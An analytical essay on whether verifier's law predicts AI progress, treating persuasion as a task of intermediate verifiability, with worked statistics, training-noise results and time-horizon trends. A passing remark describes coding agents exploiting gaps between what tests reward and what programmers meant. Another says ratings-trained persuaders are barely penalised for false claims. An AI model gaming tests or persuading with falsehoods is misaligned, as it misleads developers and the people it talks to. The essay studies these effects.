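# Persuasion as an intermediate case in verifiability-based forecasts of AI capability

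## Why forecasters ask how easily a task can be checked

Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can check the quality of an attempt at a task. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) consider it because AI has advanced unevenly and seems to have improved most at tasks that are easy to check. A computer can test a program in seconds, and AI systems have become very good at programming. Finding out whether a new diet makes people healthier takes years, so a model can learn little about diets through trial and error.

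In verifiability-based forecasts, AI improves fastest at tasks where success is easy to check. Persuasion has *intermediate verifiability*, meaning that researchers can measure its outcome, but only with substantial noise, delay or cost. A survey can measure whether people changed their minds, but it takes time and needs human participants, whose answers vary for reasons unrelated to the persuader.

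Suppose 2,000 people join a study about a proposed congestion charge. A random half talk to a chatbot that argues for the charge, while the other half, the control group, talk to the same chatbot about cooking. Afterwards, 46% of the people who heard the argument support the charge, against 40% of the control group. The *persuasive effect* is the difference in average outcome between the people who met the persuader and the control group, here 6 percentage points (pp). A before-and-after comparison can mislead. If support had been 37% a week earlier, the whole 9-point rise would be attributed to the chatbot, although 3 of those points came from something else, perhaps the news. The study can measure the effect only for the group, since nobody can tell which of the 1,000 *persuadees* (the people whose attitude or behaviour a persuader tries to change) support the charge because of the chatbot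 and which would have supported it anyway.

### How a check becomes training

A small programming task might be to write a function that sorts a list of dates. It comes with ten tests, each containing an unsorted list and the correct order.

A language model first goes through *pre-training*, in which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, including code, and training adjusts the model after each batch of predictions. It can then write plausible date-sorting functions, some right and some wrong. All later training is called *post-training*. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of correct functions, which it learns to imitate token by token. Or they may use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes functions, a computer scores them, and training makes functions like the high-scoring ones more likely.

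Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, describe a common version of the procedure. The model attempts the same problem 16 times, and each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 date-sorting functions pass all ten tests and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing function has an advantage of +1.7 and each failing one −0.6. The update then makes the model more likely to produce the passing functions and less likely to produce the failing ones. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

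Many outputs, such as an argument for a congestion charge, come with no tests. For these, developers can collect human judgements, train a *reward model* to predict how well an output will do, and use its prediction in place of the real outcome. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models as proxies for the true objective and notes that the data used for this kind of training is noisier.

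Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute even with perfect tests. Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, notes that it gives one score at the end of an attempt that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, whereas pre-training gives a signal at every token. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, estimates that a model gains about 3 bits of information per token during most of pre-training. A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit for the whole attempt, and only when passes and failures are equally common. If one attempt in a thousand passes, the average verdict carries about a hundredth of a bit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concludes that reinforcement learning comes near the information density of pre-training only at the very end, when the model is already reasonably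 good. Because each attempt takes so much compute, whether the training is worth running depends heavily on the cost and quality of the verdicts.

### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, made a general claim out of this. *Verifier's law* holds that "the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to" how verifiable that task is. Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability here has five components:

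1. **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. **Fast to verify:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Scalable to verify:** many checks can run at the same time.
4. **Low noise:** the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are, which a bare pass or fail does not allow.

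Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Karpathy calls verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn, and asks whether a model can "practice" the task, which means starting it afresh, attempting it many times, and getting an automatic score for each attempt.

When graders agree about what is good, their verdicts all move a model in the same direction during training. When they disagree, an update that follows one grader partly undoes an update that follows another. There is less agreement about what counts as good code than programming's reputation suggests. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave agents 18 issues from two open-source repositories and scored the results both with the original developers' tests and by hand. The agents, which dated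 from early 2025, often wrote code that worked but that a maintainer could not have used without changes.

The speed and scale of checking determine how many times a model can try, fail and adjust. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, each run had 768 update steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, so a computer had to test 786,432 programs. This was a modest academic experiment on small models, but it still required more judgments than any survey panel could supply.

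The effect of noise depends on its kind. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out a simple case in which every answer is either right or wrong and the check sometimes errs. Let J be the share of right answers that the check accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A test suite that passes 95% of correct programs and 25% of faulty ones has J = 0.7. If p is the model's current share of wrong answers, it changes during training as

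dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the scores. As long as J is above zero, p falls towards zero. Random errors make it fall more slowly but do not alter where it ends up. At J = 0 the check is no better than a coin toss and learning stops, and below zero the model gets steadily worse.

Experiments support this up to a point. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on 374 short Python problems and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the model ended within 1 percentage point of one trained on clean results, although the confidence interval allows a loss of nearly 3 points. With 40% reversed, performance fell substantially. The reversals were chosen anew each time a problem was repeated, so the errors could average out.

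Errors that repeat do more damage than random ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on mathematics problems with answer keys that were wrong and stayed wrong. Its accuracy was 8–10% lower than with correct keys, and no better than if training had rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box. Zhu and Kang also found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right in the data from earlier experiments, which had suggested that models learn almost as well from wrong keys. They then tested mistakes that human annotators had made on their own. In a sample of 600 questions for translation into database queries, 372 had faulty reference answers, and training on the faulty versions lowered accuracy by 5–12%. Wei's condition of low noise thus covers two kinds of error. *Noise* in the strict sense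 is random error that averages out over many trials. *Systematic error* is a constant gap between what a check rewards and what people want, which more trials do not remove.

Continuous reward matters most when success is rare. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a family of programming puzzles in an invented language, which it initially could not solve even once in 128 attempts. Pass/fail training failed because every attempt scored zero. Partial credit for each test passed led to some improvement, but progress stalled with the rate of complete solutions still below 0.01%. Training succeeded when a period of partial credit was followed by a switch to pass/fail. Performance barely changed for about 450 further steps, and then the model abruptly learned to solve nearly the whole family.

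The benefit is much smaller on ordinary problems. In the main experiment of Li and colleagues, partial credit sped up early learning, but the final success rates were 40.9% with it and 40.6% without. Finer scoring helps only if a higher score means an answer is closer to correct, and the share of tests a program passes was a poor guide to that. A crude shortcut can pass most of the tests, while a program that needs only one small fix can fail most of them.

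So there are decent reasons to believe the direction of Wei's claim, but "proportional" implies a more precise relationship. Wei gives no unit for verifiability or ease of training, no weights for the five conditions, and no timetable beyond a belief that AI will solve any solvable problem meeting all five within a few years. The law therefore only ranks tasks. It implies that AI should improve more slowly at a task that meets some conditions well and others badly than at date-sorting, but not whether that means half the speed or a hundredth of it. Estimating the difference requires measurements of progress in particular domains.

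Wei's historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them so far. But, as Wei notes, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular. Because the record consists almost entirely of easily checked tasks, it cannot show how much slower progress is on other tasks.

### Checks in training and checks at run time

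The checks described so far are *training-time checks*, which developers use to score a model's attempts while training it. A *run-time check* is one the model can apply while working, to find and fix its mistakes. A task may have one kind of check without the other.

In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim gives competition mathematics as an example. During training, the developers have the answer key, so checking an answer is trivial. A model facing a new problem has no key, and checking a bare answer is then almost as hard as solving the problem. Checking is easier in programming, where a model that has only a written description of a function can draft its own tests, run them, and revise the function until it passes. These tests are weaker than the developers' own, because a model that misread the description may repeat the mistake in its tests. Kim notes that a model can often split a problem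 into parts, some of which it can check more reliably than the whole. In a few cases, a system can run the full check while it works on the problem. Google's AlphaEvolve searches for solutions by guess and check, and Wei gives the example of using it to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size. The system can check whether a proposed arrangement fits and measure the size of the outer hexagon.

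Ryan Greenblatt, writing in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), argues that an easy check helps at both stages. Companies can train against it, and the finished model can go on working against it for as long as someone pays for the computation. Greenblatt sorts tasks into three tiers:

- tasks that the AI can check for itself, easily and cheaply;
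- tasks that developers can readily check for training or evaluation, but that the AI cannot easily check while it works;
- tasks that are harder to check altogether.

Greenblatt estimates that performance drops sharply when the AI cannot check its own work. The further drop when developers cannot readily check it either is much smaller. This is because current models often show poor judgement without noticing it. A good test suite exposes the resulting errors and the model tries something else, so few of them are fatal. Without one, errors stay in the work and later steps build on them. This matters for persuasion because a model in the middle of a conversation has no control group to check its results against.

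Greenblatt's evidence is a set of very large software projects, some of them personal experiments, in which AI agents did what looked like months of useful work with little supervision. Greenblatt measures performance by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time. This horizon appeared to be about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's standard set of tasks. Greenblatt had expected it to be about 4 times longer. These figures are one close observer's estimates, and the two sets of tasks differ in more than how easy they are to check.

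One of those other differences may explain much of the gap between the top tier and the others. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a commenter argued that these tasks are also unusually easy to divide. Someone reimplementing an existing program can pick one failing test, look up how the original behaves, fix that one thing and hand over to the next person. A huge team could finish the project that way even if each member knew little about it, and would probably produce the same low-quality code as the AI agents. The commenter thought that for the longest tasks this mattered more than developers' ability to train against a check. Greenblatt broadly agreed, with some reservations about how to measure it. If the commenter is right, part of the gap has nothing to do with verifiability, and a forecast that attributes all of it to checking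 will be too pessimistic about tasks that are hard to check but easy to divide.

### Whether verifiability belongs to the task

The law and the tiers both treat verifiability as a fixed property of a task. Wei qualifies this by noting that advance work can make a task easier to check. Once someone has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests, each later check takes little effort. Verifiability also depends on how good the attempts are, which is a bigger problem for forecasters.

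One researcher asked 12 models, spanning three years of progress, to reproduce a 2018 experiment in which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei tested debate as a way of supervising AI. Each model had three tries. In that experiment, a small neural network, the judge, learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six visible pixels. Two players then take turns uncovering pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both choose their moves by searching ahead through possible games. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met.

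Almost every attempt to reproduce the experiment failed until GPT-5, so when attempts were judged only as successes or failures, the ability seemed to arrive all at once. But the number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onwards, three years before the overall verdict changed. GPT-3 strayed from the task almost immediately. GPT-4 Turbo left empty placeholders for the difficult parts. One of o1's three attempts was the first to contain a real search and a real debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle errors, such as omitting a minus sign, which made the two opponents cooperate. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded.

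The early failures matter most for verifier's law. The first models' programs were so far from correct that a checker would have had almost nothing to grade, and in 2023 a sensible observer might have concluded that developers could not train models on the assignment. Once models wrote partly working programs, the same 14 requirements separated good attempts from bad ones. The equation of Rad and colleagues gives a similar result: when every answer is wrong, p equals 1, the right-hand side is zero, and a model learns nothing even from a flawless check. However, this was one assignment with one grader, and the grader could list the requirements because people had already done the experiment and published it. No such list exists for research that nobody has done yet, and better attempts alone will not produce one.

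The programmer Alperen Keles first argued that verifiability is the limit on what AI can learn, then made a related correction, changing "verifiability" to "verifiable progress". Keles contrasted chess with factorising large numbers into primes. Checking a proposed factorisation takes one multiplication, but this check is of limited use for learning because a wrong pair of factors gives hardly any hint of the right pair. A chess player, by contrast, can repeatedly improve by a small amount and measure the improvement by games won.

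A task can also become harder to check as models improve. According to a comment on the page for *The Verification Horizon*, a paper about scoring coding agents, stronger agents keep finding new gaps between what the tests reward and what the programmer meant, so developers have to keep rebuilding the tests. Code is easy to check partly because of this continuing work.

Verifier's law still holds despite these objections if it is read as a claim about a task, a check and a model together. Cheaper and faster checking should mean faster learning if the model succeeds at least occasionally, or gets far enough to earn meaningful partial credit, and if the check distinguishes its better attempts from its worse ones without a constant bias. The training experiments support that much, but they do not support permanently sorting tasks into the checkable and the uncheckable. A forecaster who places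 a task on the scale has to specify the model, the scoring and the cost per verdict, and should expect the placement to go out of date.

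## How well can persuasion be checked?

Where persuasion falls on Wei's scale depends on what counts as success. A charity wants a donation before the conversation ends. Campaigners for a congestion charge want support that lasts until the council consults people in a month. A political party wants votes. The table compares these outcomes on the five conditions. It also includes tested code as an easy case and, as hard cases, Wei's example of a new diet and research judgement (choosing which questions deserve years of work). The entries are rough judgements.

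| Task | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Mostly | Seconds | Hundreds of thousands of checks | Yes | Share of tests passed |
| Donation at the end of a chat | Yes | Minutes | Thousands of people | No | Amount given |
| Attitude just after a chat | Partly | Minutes | Thousands of people | No | 0–100 rating |
| Attitude a month later | Partly | A month | Thousands, minus dropouts | No, and the effect is smaller | 0–100 rating |
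| Vote | Yes, but secret | Until the election | One election at a time | No | No |
| New diet's long-term benefit | Mostly | Years | Thousands of people | No | Yes, such as rates of disease |
| Research judgment | Little agreement | Years | Very few cases | No | Hardly |

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure it by asking people to rate their attitudes just after a chat. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, people in the UK rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and then rated the statements again. Many people can do this at once, and the scale can detect small changes. But even this very large project collected only about 91,000 persuasive conversations in five months. The modest coding experiment by Li and colleagues tested more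 than eight times as many programs. Paying participants to judge that many persuasion attempts would cost about £2.2 million at £12 an hour and 14 minutes per conversation, which are typical figures for a later set of experiments.

A donation does better on objective truth, because the money is what the charity wants, whereas a rating only indicates what someone believes. Both outcomes have intermediate verifiability. An attitude measured a month later barely qualifies as intermediate, because the scores arrive so slowly. If each of the 768 update steps in the run by Li and colleagues required a month's wait for scores, the run would take 64 years. Developers could avoid waiting at every step by collecting one large batch of delayed ratings and training a reward model on it. They would then depend on the model's predictions of lasting change, which they could test only about twelve times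 a year.

Votes, like the diet, are hard to check. Ballots are secret, so researchers have to ask people how they voted, and a country holds few elections. Political scientists have nevertheless run experiments for two decades on whether campaign contact changes voters' minds, as Kalla and Broockman describe in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*. These experiments are enough to evaluate a method of campaigning, but they are far too slow for training a model by trial and error. Sales are easier to check. An online shop can show each visitor one of two messages and record who buys, without paying anyone to take part. This check is still noisy, but it is fast and could cover millions of people.

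### What the noise costs

Suppose that people's ratings after a conversation have a standard deviation σ of 20 points, and that reply A truly moves people δ = 2 points further than reply B. The value of δ is an assumption, while σ is close to the standard deviation, adjusted for each person's starting attitude, that can be calculated from the confidence intervals in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

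One persuadee reads reply A and another reads reply B. The gap between their ratings averages 2 points, but its standard deviation is σ√2, or about 28 points. The chance that the better reply gets the higher rating is therefore

P(A beats B) = Φ(δ / (σ√2)) = Φ(2 / 28.3) ≈ 0.53

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. This is barely better than tossing a coin. A reliable comparison requires groups of people, and the usual formula for the size of each group is

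n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² = 2 × 7.85 × 400/4 ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% *power*). Finding the better of two replies therefore takes roughly 1,600 people per group. At the rates above, that means over 700 hours of conversation and nearly £9,000.

The test suite from the earlier example, which passes 95% of correct programs and 25% of faulty ones, can also compare two date-sorting functions, one correct and one faulty. The correct function alone passes 71% of the time, the faulty one alone passes about 1% of the time, and otherwise the two tie. If a coin toss settles ties, the suite picks the correct function 85% of the time, in seconds and at almost no cost.

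The number of people needed in each group grows with the square of σ/δ, so it varies widely with the question. If a chatbot moves attitudes by 13 points more than a control conversation does, about 40 people per group are enough to detect the effect. Detecting a 1-point difference between two good replies takes more than 6,000 per group. Showing that a model can persuade therefore takes far fewer people than finding out which of its replies persuade best. Training depends on comparing replies, and the differences between them may shrink as the model's weaker replies disappear.

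Measuring persuasion after a delay requires even more people. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the 2-point advantage of reply A shrinks in proportion, to about 0.8 points, each group needs nearly 10,000 people. In the later experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted persuadees again after a median of ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. If reply A's advantage shrank by the same proportion, each group would need about 70,000 people, before allowing for those who do not return.

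These figures overstate the difficulty of learning in one respect, because a developer does not need to be sure which reply is better in every pair. Training can pool weak evidence from thousands of conversations about different issues. The equation of Rad and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much that helps. Suppose the check accepts any reply rated above the midpoint between the average ratings for A and B. It accepts the better reply 52% of the time and the worse one 48%, so J is 0.04, compared with 0.7 for the test suite. Learning still goes in the right direction, but about 18 times more slowly.

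Even that is optimistic, because the equation describes the average course of training and leaves out the noise from each batch of scores. Averaging out that noise takes a number of attempts that grows with 1/J², about 300 times as many here as with the test suite. The usual training method also compares 16 attempts at the same problem. Someone who has heard one argument for the congestion charge can't serve as a fresh persuadee for another, so 16 attempts need 16 people, and differences between those people affect the scores. If the true quality of the replies has a standard deviation of 2 points, it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in scores.

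### Errors that more people do not remove

Noise in persuasion comes from everything that moves a rating apart from the reply. One persuadee has just paid a parking fine, and another has misread the scale. Random assignment spreads such accidents across both groups. If the check also has a systematic error of size b, the average squared error of a mean rating from n people is

b² + σ²/n

and recruiting more people shrinks only the second term.

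The clearest example is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). Chatbots tried to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions, and the researchers measured both support for the petition and actual signatures. In the second of two experiments, presenting facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for raising support but the worst for getting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. In the first experiment, prompting the model to present facts about the issue raised support nearly three times as much as other prompts did, but produced no more signatures.

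Hackenburg and colleagues also report almost no correlation between a condition's effect on support and its effect on signing: 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. This is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8 would fit the eight points in the second experiment, and noise in each point pulls the estimate towards zero. The repeated result for issue facts is stronger evidence. A plausible reason for that result is that support rose mainly among people who had not already backed the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from those who had.

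A developer who wanted signatures but trained on support ratings would therefore reward the wrong strategy. In Rad and colleagues' terms, J would be below zero for the choice between issue facts and the alternatives, and more data would only make the model favour facts more consistently. The model would still get signatures, since every strategy beat the control conversation, but fewer than it could with a better strategy.

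An immediate rating can also misrepresent lasting change, and by different amounts for different topics. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked to a chatbot for five minutes about how Republicans think about environmental policy. They felt warmer towards Republicans afterwards, but most of the gain had faded within a week. By contrast, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI dialogue made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that the full effect remained after 14 days. So a developer cannot estimate lasting change by multiplying every immediate rating by the same number.

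Some quicker checks, such as asking people how much they trusted a chatbot or how persuasive they found it, measure the wrong thing. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on conversations about charitable giving in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language and personality altered people's trust and empathy, but did not consistently alter their decisions to donate. Ratings of attitude are also inadequate if the developer wants honest persuasion. In the experiments that pitted AI against expert humans, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with attitude change, and the people being persuaded could barely tell when a partner was making more false claims. A model that learns from such ratings receives almost no penalty for saying false things.

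### Finding a persuasive message and recognising one

There is a theoretical argument that persuasion is easier to check than all this suggests. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treats persuasion as a choice of facts. The persuader has a collection of true facts and wants someone to believe a claim E with probability at least p. The problem is to decide whether some selection R of the facts, once disclosed, would be enough:

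π(E | R) ≥ p

Here π stands for the persuadee's own probabilities, and the persuadee updates them correctly on whatever the persuader discloses.

It is hard to select facts by testing them one at a time, because each fact can change what the others imply. Imagine eight equally likely possibilities, four of which make the claim true, so belief starts at 50%. One fact leaves three possibilities open, only one of them favourable, and belief drops to 33%. A second fact, taken alone, also lowers belief to 33%, but leaves two different unfavourable possibilities open. If the favourable possibility is the same in both cases, the two facts together rule out everything else, and belief rises to 100%. A persuader who tested the facts one at a time would have discarded both. With 30 facts, there are about a billion possible selections.

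Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is *NP-complete*. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed selection, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Wei sees the same asymmetry in sudoku. If it held for real persuasion, persuasion would belong near code in forecasts based on verifiability.

In *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, Grastien (2025) identifies an error in the published proof. Wojtowicz tried to show that a fast way to solve the persuasion problem would also give a fast way to solve *exact cover*, a problem already known to be hard, in which one must choose sets that together contain every item exactly once. But Wojtowicz confused collections in which no item belongs to every set with collections in which no item belongs to more than one set. The sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} meet the first condition but not the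 second.

The proof also requires the persuadee to become completely certain, which makes a persuasive selection easy to find. Disclosing another true fact can only rule out possibilities, so if any selection produces certainty, disclosing everything does too. Grastien then gives a new proof with a threshold below certainty. Here each fact rules out some possibilities that count against the claim and some that support it. The persuader has to rule out all the harmful ones without needlessly ruling out any helpful ones, which amounts to finding an exact cover. Finding a persuasive selection is therefore still hard, but for a different reason.

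Wojtowicz proves that checking is easy when a computer can look up the persuadee's probabilities in a table and do some arithmetic. Nobody has such a table for a real person, and surveys of thousands of people are meant to fill it in. In practice, people are bad at recognising persuasive messages. The political scientist Joshua Kalla and colleagues asked political professionals and members of the public to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. The professionals did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), and neither group did much better than chance, as Cosmos reports in *No-one is good at judging spin*.

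The hardness of finding a message may not carry over very far either, because it is a worst-case result, and Wojtowicz points out that some cases are easy. When each fact counts for or against the claim on its own, a persuader can pick the favourable ones. Political conversation may often be like this. In the comparison of AI with expert humans, the number of factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across 13 groups of persuaders. That is a correlation between averages, and a well-chosen combination of facts might still do better. But it suggests that a model can be quite persuasive by supplying many relevant facts, without searching through a billion selections.

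### Checking in the middle of a conversation

Developers can check persuasion during training by surveying people to measure attitude change, though this is slow and expensive. The model has much less evidence to use during a conversation. A coding model can test and discard fifty drafts, but a chatbot cannot try multiple replies on the same person. Once the person has read one reply, the model cannot observe what a different one would have done. This puts persuasion in Greenblatt's second tier, where developers can readily check the results but the AI cannot do so while it works, although "readily" understates the cost of the surveys.

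A model could practise on a simulated person instead. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested such simulations, called digital twins, by giving language models people's answers to more than 500 questions and asking the models to answer new questions as those people would. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the simulated and real answers averaged only about 0.20. The twins' average answer to a question was off by 0.35 standard deviations, which made it about as accurate as a survey of ten people. With a standard deviation of 20 points, that is an error of 7 points, larger than the 2-point difference between the replies in the worked example. Simulating more twins would not reduce this error, because it is systematic.

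Some of the error might cancel out when a model compares two replies on the same simulated person. Peng and colleagues note that in earlier work, language models reproduced the direction of experimental effects but exaggerated their size. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. Simulated persuadees may therefore become a usable check sooner than the twins' results suggest. For now, they also tend to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, playing a customer, was polite in 49% of its turns, while real customers were polite in 15%. A persuader that practised on such simulated customers would rarely encounter hostility.

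Developers can also supply the chatbot with a reward model, trained on measured attitude change, that scores several drafts before the chatbot sends one. This works at run time, but the scores are predictions based on other people's reactions.

A more serious objection is that the person being persuaded already provides a check. Someone who answers "but my mother can't use the bus" has told the model where its argument failed, and the model can address the problem in its next reply. Conversation does persuade better than fixed text. In the *Levers* experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%.

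However, a conversation of several turns also contains far more material than 200 words, and evidence suggests that the amount matters a great deal. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points. The limited AI had about as many turns as the unlimited one (6.4 against 6.5), and so about as many chances to learn from the persuadee's answers, but it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Knowing more about the persuadee seems to help only a little. In the *Levers* experiments, personalisation, which could include the person's starting attitude and their reasons for it, added less than half a point on average. Neither result isolates the value of feedback, but an experiment could do so by giving some chatbots the persuadee's real answers and others the answers of someone else who had talked about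 the same issue.

Even when the persuadee's answers are useful, they are harder to interpret than a failed software test, which shows that the program is wrong. "I suppose that's fair" might mean agreement, politeness or boredom. The model can use such answers to repair an obvious misunderstanding, but not to measure a 2-point difference. The persuadee therefore provides a weak run-time check, which puts persuasion somewhat above the bottom of the second tier.

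The placement changes if the AI's task is a whole campaign instead of one conversation. An agent that has to raise money from a million people can send each of two appeals to a few thousand of them, count the donations, and send the better appeal to everyone else. It can repeat this until it runs out of people to contact. This gives the agent a real run-time check, with the same noise as before but enough people to average it out. A fundraising chatbot that can see payments arrive is somewhere in between. It can tell when it has succeeded and keep trying until then, but it cannot find out whether another reply would have raised more.

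## What growth rate the theory predicts

Verifier's law ranks tasks but attaches no rates to them. Getting from the law to a forecast for persuasion takes an argument with three premises:

1. AI improves faster at tasks with better checks.
2. Persuasion's checks are of middling quality.
3. Differences in investment, in headroom (the room left for improvement) and in *spillover* (improvement in one skill caused by general progress or by training on other skills) do not outweigh the difference in checks.

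If all three hold, AI should improve at persuasion more slowly than at code but faster than at skills with no usable check, such as research judgement.

The claim about how persuasion can be checked is reasonably safe for donations and for attitudes just after a chat, but doubtful for votes. The other two premises need more support. The conclusion is also about how fast AI improves, whereas much of the evidence for verifier's law is about how well it performs. An AI can be far worse at one task than another and still improve equally fast at both.

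### Measured rates of progress

The most widely used measure of progress is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it is calculated from a curve relating a model's success rate to the time each task takes a human expert. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure beyond METR's own software tasks. Horizons for software, science questions and maths contests were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar pace, about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months.

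The computer-use result shows that inferring a rate of growth from a level of capability is misleading. Self-driving fits the premise better. Engineers learn from a car's failures, so when a car goes from failing once in ten hours to once in a thousand, each lesson takes a hundred times as much driving. Persuasion has a similar problem, since telling two good replies apart takes far more people than telling a good one from a bad one. But the self-driving result comes from one product made by one company, and METR had to use a different method to measure it.

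METR also warned that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so the 2025 comparison contains few of the hard-to-check tasks needed to test the premise properly.

Progress on software has since sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (confidence interval 5 to 66). In November the horizon was about a human work week and was doubling every 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information that Faisal (2026) repeats in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human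 Work*.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) connects the acceleration to reinforcement learning. On three of the four capability measures Epoch studied, which are concentrated in maths and programming, "reasoning" models improved two to three times faster than earlier models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with much more reinforcement learning, which depends on checks. The premise would lead us to expect this result, but Epoch had no measure of progress on tasks that are hard to check.

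Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML, fits the premise poorly because progress on it did not accelerate, even though it scores machine-learning programs automatically. Epoch suggests that this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a set-up developers have not focused on in training. Epoch could also have missed an acceleration, since it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If Epoch's explanation is right, making a task easy to check makes little difference until developers train on something similar.

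In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The ratio was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks but fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment does not include a matching estimate for badly specified tasks, so it does not test the premise. But if progress is accelerating only on well-specified tasks, persuasion will fall further behind code even if progress on persuasion never slows.

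There is much less evidence about tasks without good checks. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, has the impression that AI judgement is improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks. METR's capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers some work of this kind. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet the best models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", though nobody can say how that compares with four-month doublings. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. This is a general obstacle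 for the theory, because measuring how fast a skill improves also requires a check.

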